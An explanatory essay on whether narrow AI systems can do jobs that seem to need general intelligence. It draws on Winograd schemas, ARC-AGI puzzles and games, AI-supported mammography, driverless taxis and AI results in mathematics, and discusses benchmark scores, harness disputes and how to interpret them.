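In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A French translator has to work this out, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine, so "it" becomes *il* in the first sentence and *elle* in the second.

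The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of such pairs in 2011. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar pair in the 1970s. Levesque and his colleagues wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation and can do well by being evasive. In their test, a program must identify what the pronoun refers to.

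Researchers thought resolving the pronoun would take common sense because the two sentences have the same grammar and almost the same words. A program that ignores the changed word has to give the same answer both times, so it gets exactly half of the questions right. To do better, it must connect "big" and "small" with what fits into what.

Programs did badly at first. At a contest in 2016, the best entry got 58% right on a preliminary set of questions, where guessing would have got about 45%. Nobody came near the 90% needed for the prize. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on 285 of the original sentences to 2018, with a score of 57.1%, or about 20 more correct answers than guessing would give. In 2019 a language model called RoBERTa scored 90.1%, about as well as people do. Researchers had trained it to fill in missing words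 in a huge amount of ordinary text, and then on pronoun problems.

The test prevents a program from succeeding through associations among the words that both sentences share, but the program can still succeed through associations with the word that changes. Suppose a tree falls on a roof, and the owner has "it" repaired in one sentence and chopped up in the other. People often write about repairing roofs and chopping up trees, so a program could get both answers right from how often those words appear together, without using any knowledge of what falling trees do. It is hard to write hundreds of pairs without including some like this. Researchers have proposed requiring programs to choose the right explanation as well, but such questions are even harder to write.

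Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, accept that machines have beaten the test, and attribute this to large language models given further training on problems of this kind. They describe the sentences only as seeming to require common sense, which seems right. The high scores prove that a program can resolve these pronouns without anyone writing down the rules of common sense, but leave open whether it used facts about sizes or shortcuts, since both would lead to the same answers.

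### A narrow job can need wide knowledge

A system can be narrow in what it does or in what it has learned from. Deep Blue was narrow in both ways, and so is NLLB. The best tuned translation models of 2025 and the version of RoBERTa that resolved pronouns performed narrow tasks, but they had learned from text on almost every subject. Translation and pronoun resolution therefore support the task claim only if a narrow solution is allowed to contain wide knowledge. Researchers were right that translation needs a lot of context, which is partly why they called it AI-complete.

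Wide knowledge is still much less than a full mind. RoBERTa could not plan a dinner or hold a conversation. Nor does a translation program need beliefs that it revises when it hears some news. It has to use the fact that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens, but it never has to reconsider it. (Whether it understands the story at all is a separate question, which the philosopher John Searle raised with his "Chinese room".)

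It is also unclear how much of a general model translation needs. A model with 7 billion parameters can translate well in many languages, so developers can apparently leave out a good deal. We would expect this if, as Robin Hanson guesses, most of the brain's tools are idle during any one job. But there seems to be a limit to how far a model can be shrunk. The findings of WMT26's model compression contest are subtitled "No Free Lunch at Extreme Compression", according to the programme Machine Translate published.

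None of this is much evidence for the claim about humans, because language models learn from far more text than any translator could read in a lifetime. Machines translate very badly into Maasai, for example, presumably because so little Maasai text is available, but a child in a Maasai-speaking family learns the language without reading any.

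## Puzzles designed to resist specialised training

AlphaZero got very good at Go by playing an enormous number of games against itself, and translation models learned from more text than anyone could read. In 2019 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that such success is poor evidence of intelligence. With enough training data, or enough knowledge built in by hand, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

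Suppose two programs start knowing nothing about chess and end up equally good at it, one after 200 games and the other after 20 million. By Chollet's definition, the first learned far more intelligently. A program that needed only ten games because its designers had given it Deep Blue's library of openings would deserve less credit. A fair test therefore has to use tasks that nobody has practised and control for what the test-takers already know.

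### A new rule for every puzzle

Chollet's own test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples, typically three, of a grid before and after some change, and the solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

In the puzzle numbered 4cd1b7b2, the grids are four cells by four and some cells are blank. With numbers for the colours and 0 for a blank, a grid of this kind might be:

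| Grid to complete | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 1 2 3 | 4 1 2 3 |
| 0 3 1 0 | 2 3 1 4 |
| 3 0 4 1 | 3 2 4 1 |
| 0 4 0 2 | 1 4 3 2 |

The solver has to discover from the examples that each colour appears once in every row and every column. The top row is missing a 4 and the third row a 2. The second row is missing both, but the left-hand column already has a 4 at the top, so the 2 goes on the left.

A programmer could write a few lines of code to complete any grid like this one, but the code would be useless for a puzzle about extending a line until it hits an obstacle. Every puzzle follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for them one by one. Solving them requires only ideas that children typically have before the age of four, such as objects, simple shapes and small numbers, and no language or facts about the world. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

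The puzzles were much harder for programs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying out combinations of handwritten operations. Language models also did badly until companies began training them to reason at length before answering. In 2025 Chollet and his colleagues released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

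### The Tiny Recursive Model

It was tempting to conclude that only a large general system could do well on such puzzles. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, then described the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with 7 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smaller of the two best translation models. It did better than several large language models of the time, though not all of them:

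| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 16% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 67% | 16% |

The model keeps revising a draft. It works with three sets of numbers: the puzzle grid (x), its current answer (y) and a hidden state (z), which serves as something like rough notes. It proceeds as follows:

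1. The network updates z, using x, y and the old z. It does this six times.
2. The same network updates y once, using z and the old y.
3. The model goes through steps 1 and 2 three times, which makes one round.
4. It does up to 16 rounds, each starting from the y and z that the last one produced.

Each round runs the network 21 times, so 16 rounds run it 336 times. In the example above, an early y might have a 4 at the left of the second row. The next z could encode the clash with the 4 above it, and the next y could have a 2 there instead. This is only an illustration, because training determines what z contains. During training, the program compares y with the correct answer after every round, so the network learns to improve partly wrong answers.

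A larger network, with four layers instead of two and fewer repetitions to compensate, solved 80% of hard Sudokus, compared with 87% for the smaller one. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise too much when they have so few examples to learn from.

### Labels, variations and votes

The model had more help than its size suggests. Before training, a program makes 1,000 variations of each puzzle by rotating or reflecting the grids, swapping the colours and shifting the pattern. Each variation has its own label, a set of numbers adjusted during training. At test time, the model answers all 1,000 variations, and the most common answer becomes its final answer.

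In December 2025, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, measured how much some of this help mattered. They used a public copy of the model with slightly different settings and tested it on 400 puzzles:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| All variations, with voting | 40% |
| One version of each puzzle, no voting | 29% |
| With voting, but stopping after the first step of revision | 38% |
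| With voting, but with a blank or wrong label | 0% |

Voting therefore added about 11 percentage points, while repeated revision at test time added only about two. Revision may still matter during training. The effect of the extra training data is less clear, because Roye-Azar and colleagues trained two new models, one with and one without the variations, but stopped after 0.3% of the usual training, when both still solved almost nothing.

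The model scored zero because it could not tell which rule to use without the label. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that in tests of this kind the model does not see the examples when it answers. It has already trained on them, and the label is its only link to what they showed. It is like a student who has practised from a workbook and then sits an exam that gives only page numbers and new grids. The student needs the page number to know which rule to use. The result doesn't show that the model had memorised the answers, because it never trained on them.

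The labels do count against the model's adaptability. A person can look at a new puzzle and start solving it, but the Tiny Recursive Model first has to train on the examples. Jolicoeur-Martineau's training run for the whole set took about three days on four powerful processors. The network also did not have to discover that rotating or recolouring a whole puzzle leaves its rule intact, because a person built that knowledge into the variations. By Chollet's standard, some of the 45% score reflects training and built-in knowledge rather than adaptability. But 29% without voting is impressive for such a small network, and an even smaller one, CompressARC, solved 20% of the puzzles with 76,000 parameters, training from scratch on one puzzle at a time.

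Some of large models' scores may also come from training on similar puzzles. When Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think solved these puzzles, its written reasoning referred to the colours correctly, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention the test. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. A developer can also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. Chollet and colleagues believe that such training has raised scores on both sets of puzzles, deliberately or not, but can't determine by how much.

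### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

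The designers checked that two games were really different by comparing the lengths of programs that could solve them. If one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. The designers kept 110 of the games private and made these harder than the 25 public ones, with mostly different mechanics.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If people typically complete a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is:

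(h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as people on a level scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The most a model can score on any level is 115%, and it gets nothing for levels it doesn't complete. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. A model completes level 1 in 10 actions, takes 20 each for levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%)/15, or 15%, although it completed three of the five levels. The final score is the average over all the games.

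### Who counts as human

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two members of the public completed each game, usually out of about ten who tried. This doesn't mean that a typical person would complete them all. According to the figures in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

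The human standard for the number of actions was also disputed. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but changed it to the median among players who completed the level, partly because one lucky early choice could decide the second-best result. If five people finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 24 and 40 actions, the standard rises from 12 actions to 20, and a model that takes 24 would score 69% instead of 25%.

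momom2, in *momom2's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the new standard still leaves out everyone who failed, and that squaring the ratio punishes slightly inefficient play for no good reason. momom2 guesses that the average person would score between 40% and 80%. OpenAI's estimate for the public games is 48%. There was a similar complaint about ARC-AGI-2, for which *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* puts the average person at about 53%, although the leaderboard lists people at 100%.

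These critics are right that "100% human, below 1% AI" misleadingly described the gap. The median of successful players is a reasonable standard for competent play, but it is not an average person's result. The dispute matters much less for a model that scores close to 100%, since it would beat the average person by any of these estimates.

### Six months of results

In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on the private games used to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported little progress by May. The scores then rose very quickly:

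| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter set-up | 99.9% |

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models that figure out how a game works generally play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected them to need much more exploration than people even when they eventually won.

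In the Standard set-up, the model can carry notes from one move to the next but loses its private reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter keeps that reasoning and summarises the earlier part of the game when the record gets too long. It gives no hints about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two changes raised the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

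TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the older model got its score in the Standard set-up. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%. Even the Standard set-up changed slightly during the year, when ARC Prize reworded the prompt to invite models to keep notes and did not retest earlier models.

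For comparing Astra with people, 99.9% seems the better figure, because the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier and would probably have done badly without that memory. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for this test, but rejects software made specially for the games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes such software, which researchers at Duke University built around a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another.

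Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, all in November 2026. These models also score at least 93% on ARC-AGI-2. But some smaller models do well only on the older puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, also from November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Its skill at grid puzzles evidently did not carry over to the games, as we would expect if much of that skill came from practice on similar puzzles.

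### Specialists and general models on the same test

Because human test scores share a general factor, a person's score on ARC-AGI-1 might be evidence about their other abilities. The Tiny Recursive Model's score is not, because a network trained on these puzzles can't translate a letter or even discuss the puzzles. Giving every puzzle a new rule stops developers from preparing for one puzzle at a time, but they can still build a system for learning rules about coloured grids, so learning something new can itself be a fairly narrow task.

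Specialists had an early lead in the games as well. In a 2025 preview contest with three hidden games, a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture won with a score of 12.6%. Months later, the leading language models scored below 1% on the full test. The scores aren't directly comparable because the games were different. The small network also relied largely on trying many actions until something worked.

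ARC Prize now tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. This is sensible, but it implies that a score alone can't establish general intelligence. We also need to know how developers built the system and what else it can do. Astra's result is strong evidence of adaptability because Astra played private games it had not seen, and because the same model also writes software and solves mathematical problems. Its developers may have trained it on similar games. That would make the result less impressive as an example of learning, but it would not make Astra a specialised system.

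Counting actions also leaves out most of what Chollet's definition was supposed to include. A model that learns a game in 20 moves may have needed an enormous amount of earlier training. Astra scored 99.9%, but running it on 55 games cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

ARC Prize does not regard Astra as artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. It had warned at the launch that a top score would not be proof of general intelligence. This makes its caution more credible than an objection raised only after a machine succeeds, a risk with Dreyfus's first-step fallacy. But the April paper also described machines that adapt very efficiently as far from achievable, and Astra's results are strong evidence against that.

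In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs, which the human players could not do. For the maze with guards, it wrote one narrow algorithm to find a route, then added others to deal with combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. A system that can write new solvers doesn't need to start with one for every task. This weakens the objection that a collection of specialised solvers would fail on any task its makers had not foreseen. The narrow programs handled much of the maze, but it took a general system to discover that there were guards.

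## Single tasks and whole jobs: reading scans and driving

Winning at Go is one task, but most jobs consist of many, and a machine that can do the main task may still be unable to do the whole job. Reading medical scans and driving a taxi are good test cases because machines have matched or beaten people at the main task in each, at least under some conditions.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to The New Republic, he said it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates this prediction from the advice to stop training people. If radiologists do much besides reading scans, the prediction could have been right about scans and the advice still wrong.

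### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence about reading scans comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*).

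The AI system scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas highlighted. Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, give the number of readings, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the rates of false alarms:

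| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings (about 1.15 per woman instead of 2.07) and found more cancers without significantly more false alarms. Cancers that appear between screenings are especially important because they tend to be more aggressive. The AI group had 12% fewer of these per woman, but chance could easily explain the difference. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, since the data were compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

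The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have taken more than two years to appear, and some might never have caused harm. Hernstrom and colleagues report that the additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding these early may save lives, but the trial has not yet followed the women long enough to show this.

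At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI did not replace radiologists. A different Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, is better evidence of what AI can do alone. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI by itself found about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. For this kind of scan, the claim about single tasks looks right.

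Regulators have begun to let software report some scans without a radiologist. In September 2026 the German company Vara announced that its system was the first in breast screening to be certified in Europe to report clearly normal mammograms on its own. At least one radiologist must still read each of the others.

### One question at a time

Breast screening suits a narrow system unusually well, because radiologists ask the same question about every image. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that most radiology models look for one condition in one type of scan. A radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work. Some platforms run hundreds together, but they produce a list of separate answers. About 60% of the models were for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which accounted for only a minority of scans.

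Even if a model correctly finds a broken rib on a baby's X-ray, someone still has to know that a baby who can't yet crawl very rarely breaks a rib by accident, and that the family's explanation therefore matters. A collection of specialised programs had the same problem with the grandmother's letter.

Narrow models can also fail at their own task when the images change. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals other than the one that supplied the training data. Sometimes the cause is just slightly different equipment. Of the models approved in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital. Training sets often leave out blurred images and doubtful diagnoses, and contain fewer scans of children, women and ethnic minorities. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as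 bleeding because they create bright streaks in the image. A person who knows that the patient has just had an operation is unlikely to make that mistake.

The Swedish trial avoids some of these doubts because it tested its system in real clinics. But it used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were fairly experienced. Vara evidently expects conditions to change, because it monitors each site's scanners and results and returns a site to full human reading if they move outside set limits.

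Adding a program to a radiologist's work can make the result worse. American clinics widely adopted an earlier kind of mammography software after 1998. Researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics and found that the seven clinics that had started using the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists who saw the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of images, while others who read the same images without prompts found 68%. The difference was largest for cancers the software had missed, which suggests that readers were reassured when they saw no prompt.

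### The rest of a radiologist's job

In 2012, an observer followed 14 radiologists around three hospitals near Vancouver for about 154 hours. Diagnostic Imaging reports that they spent only 36.4% of their time interpreting images. Health Imaging's *Noninterpretative duties gobble more than half of the work day* adds that preparing and monitoring scans took 12.7%, and image-guided procedures, such as steering a needle to a tumour, took 10.9%. They also advised other doctors, and much of this work came as interruptions. A second study, reported by Radiology Business, found that interpretation took 52% of radiologists' time. Radiologists who work from home, reading scans that hospitals send them, presumably spend much more of their day interpreting images.

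If software did all the interpretation and everything else took as long per patient as before, the Vancouver radiologists could handle about 57% more patients. Using the 52% figure, they could handle roughly twice as many as before. That would be a large change, but even with perfect software, radiologists would still have a good deal of their job to do.

Demand for radiologists has grown so far. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that their number in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years and that their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Their caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Eadicicco (2026), in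 *This job has become the ultimate case study*, reports that the US government expects radiology employment to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Employment depends on much more than ability, so these figures don't prove that machines can't read scans. An ageing population needs more scans, and doctors order more when scanning is cheaper or faster. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists worked faster, but the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, because one fault could harm many patients.

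Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, said in 2026 that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulations changed, according to TechSpot. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called this unrealistic, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Katz's claim is plausible for screening mammograms, where trials support it, but there is much less evidence for it in the many kinds of scan that have few AI products.

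Hinton said in 2025 that his ten-year forecast had been only about analysing images. If so, it was roughly right for breast screening and premature for radiology as a whole. His advice to stop training radiologists was bad either way, since there is now a shortage of them.

### From separate parts to one trained chain

Driving a taxi differs from radiology in that the central task takes up nearly the whole job. The traditional design for a driverless car splits this task into parts, much as Dennett's programmer would:

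1. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) into a list of objects, with a position, size and speed for each.
2. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.
3. Planning compares possible paths and picks one that is safe, legal and reasonably comfortable.

Other software then controls the steering, brakes and accelerator. If a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van, the perception software identifies the cyclist and the van, the prediction software forecasts that the cyclist will pull out, and the planning software slows the car. Engineers can test and repair each part separately, which is one of the advantages Simon saw in building from stable subassemblies.

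The weakness is in how the parts connect. Suppose the cyclist glances over her shoulder, as people often do before pulling out. If the list of objects has no entry for glances, the planner can't use this information, however good it is. Training each part separately also rewards the wrong things. A perception system may be penalised equally for misplacing the cyclist and a parked car across the street by half a metre, though only the error about the cyclist is likely to matter. Programmers also have to write rules for situations that drivers settle by negotiation, such as who goes first on a narrow street.

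Many developers have therefore moved towards networks trained as a whole, from sensor data to driving decisions. When the network's driving differs from a good example, training adjusts every stage, so the early stages can learn to register glances if this improves the driving. Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University had already trained a small network to steer from camera images in the late 1980s, and the chip company Nvidia did the same with a larger one in 2016. In 2024 Tesla said that a single network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code in its driver-assistance software for city streets.

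This approach needs a great many examples, and its mistakes are harder to trace because there may be no list of objects to inspect. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has described a compromise in which the system's parts pass learned numbers to one another and can be trained together, but the system also produces a readable account of the objects and roads around the car. The task is still divided into parts, but engineers no longer decide all of what information passes between them.

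### How safely driverless taxis drive

Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less common. These figures count every such crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

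The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same cities, on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%.

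The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found in its own comparison that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police than human drivers did (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The results varied a lot between cities. Streetsblog USA (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, perhaps because of inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The institute's study covered about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about the newest software.

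Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human driver may be distracted or in an old car, and they think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Braking probably isn't the whole explanation, because Waymo's largest advantage is at intersections, where it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. But the critics are right about the standard. An average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers works for deciding whether the taxis make roads safer. We would want to compare the machine with someone sober and attentive in a modern car to find out whether it drives as well as a person can.

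The cars have also driven too few miles so far for a separate comparison of deaths. Even so, these results are strong evidence that a machine can handle ordinary city driving at least as safely as people do. They are harder to reconcile with a simple reading of Moravec's paradox, since taxis now run without a driver while radiologists, whose work is mostly looking at images, are in short supply.

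### When something unusual happens

Crash rates leave out some of what makes a good driver. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, has argued that overall figures can understate rare situations and embarrassing traffic jams, Infobae reports. A car that stops in the road because it can't interpret what is ahead may hurt nobody but still block an ambulance.

In some of these situations, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker. If the car comes to an unclear road closure, for example, the worker can look through its cameras and answer the question or suggest a route. The car still does the driving.

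In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they got through more than 7,000 that day. But some cars requested confirmation from a person, and so many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and stationary taxis added to the congestion. A human driver would have seen that the shops and street lamps were dark too, and wouldn't have needed to ask about each junction. Waymo's solution was to give the cars information about power cuts.

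Roadworks are also difficult for driverless cars. Workers move cones, close lanes and wave traffic through in ways that contradict the painted lines, so the car has to work out which instructions to follow. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although none had crashed at one in Phoenix.

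### Specialised repairs and general knowledge

Much of what remains in both jobs doesn't seem to need general cognition. Better data from other hospitals would help a model that fails on an unfamiliar scanner, and information about power cuts helps a taxi at a dark junction. Liability is a matter for laws and contracts, as with IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor. Mousa explains that it accepts only adults not already diagnosed with the disease, and refers the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. If the clinic has followed these rules, the manufacturer covers it for damages from the system's errors.

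IDx-DR also shows why a narrow system can be useful before it can handle every case. It only has to detect the cases it can't handle and leave them to people, which is often easier than solving them. Waymo's cars and Vara's mammogram reader depend on the same division of work. Detecting such cases isn't always easy, though. The model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding presumably had no signal that anything was wrong.

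Handing over unusual cases works because someone with broad knowledge is there to take them. A driverless taxi service is evidence that a narrow system can do nearly all of the driving, but it is weaker evidence for the collection claim, since people still supply some of the knowledge that joins the parts. Each repair to the system leaves fewer cases for people to handle, but nobody can list all the cases in advance, and even very rare ones happen often on public roads. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 alone. Something that happens on one ride in 100,000 would have happened about 15 times that month.

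The broad knowledge can come from a general model instead of a person. Waymo said in late 2025 that its driving system included a model built with Gemini, Google's general language model, to interpret rare scenes. In one of its examples, a car is burning beside an open lane. A system that only measured distances would tend to drive past, but a model that has learned about fires from other sources can suggest another route. Like the best translation programs, such a taxi does a narrow job partly with knowledge that nobody collected for that job.

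## Specialised and general systems compared in mathematics

Mathematics allows a more direct comparison of specialised and general systems than radiology or driving, because both kinds of system have attempted problems from the same contest and people can check the proofs. Hospitals and taxi companies rarely let a general model do the whole job, so those fields provide little evidence about which kind would do it better.

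### AlphaGeometry

In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes its two parts, a deduction engine and a language model. The engine applies the rules of geometry and algebra to the known facts until nothing new follows. Many olympiad proofs need an extra point or line, which the engine can't add to the diagram, so the language model proposes one and the engine runs again.

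Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, and that the engine's rules don't already include this theorem.

1. The engine deduces everything it can from AB = AC, doesn't reach the goal, and stops.
2. The language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now has AB = AC and BD = CD, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. Triangles whose three sides match have matching angles, so the angles at B and C are equal.

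If the third step had failed, the model would have proposed another point and the loop would have continued. This language model was itself specialised. It had been trained on a huge number of computer-generated geometry problems and could do nothing else.

AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, close to the level of a gold medallist. *ResearchClawBench* (2026) reports that its deduction engine solved 14 without the language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports a score of 25 without the model's proposals, which had seemed to supply something like a mathematician's intuition. The system in that paper added points at random, using ordinary processors and a deduction engine about 20 times faster. Handwritten rules for choosing the points solved even more problems. Olympiad geometry problems can therefore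 be solved by a narrower system than AlphaGeometry, though contestants presumably work differently, since nobody can try thousands of random points during an exam.

AlphaGeometry's restriction to geometry also limited its possible score at the olympiad. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and usually only one or two are about geometry, so even a perfect geometry program would typically earn no more than 14 of the 42 points. AlphaGeometry's successor, AlphaGeometry2 (2025), could handle more kinds of geometry problems, but not the rest of the exam.

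### From olympiad problems to open ones

In July 2025, experimental language models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points, just enough for a gold medal. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, like the contestants, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose model. Google had given its model some extra mathematical training and general hints about olympiad problems.

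Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. The result was therefore weak evidence of progress. It was better evidence of generality, because one model did well across most of the exam without a separate engine for each branch of mathematics.

General models then began to solve problems that mathematicians could not. In 2026 one of OpenAI's models resolved the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about points in the plane. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at that problem. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an early version of Astra, the model that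 later did well at ARC Prize's games. The results were in fields from group theory to cryptography.

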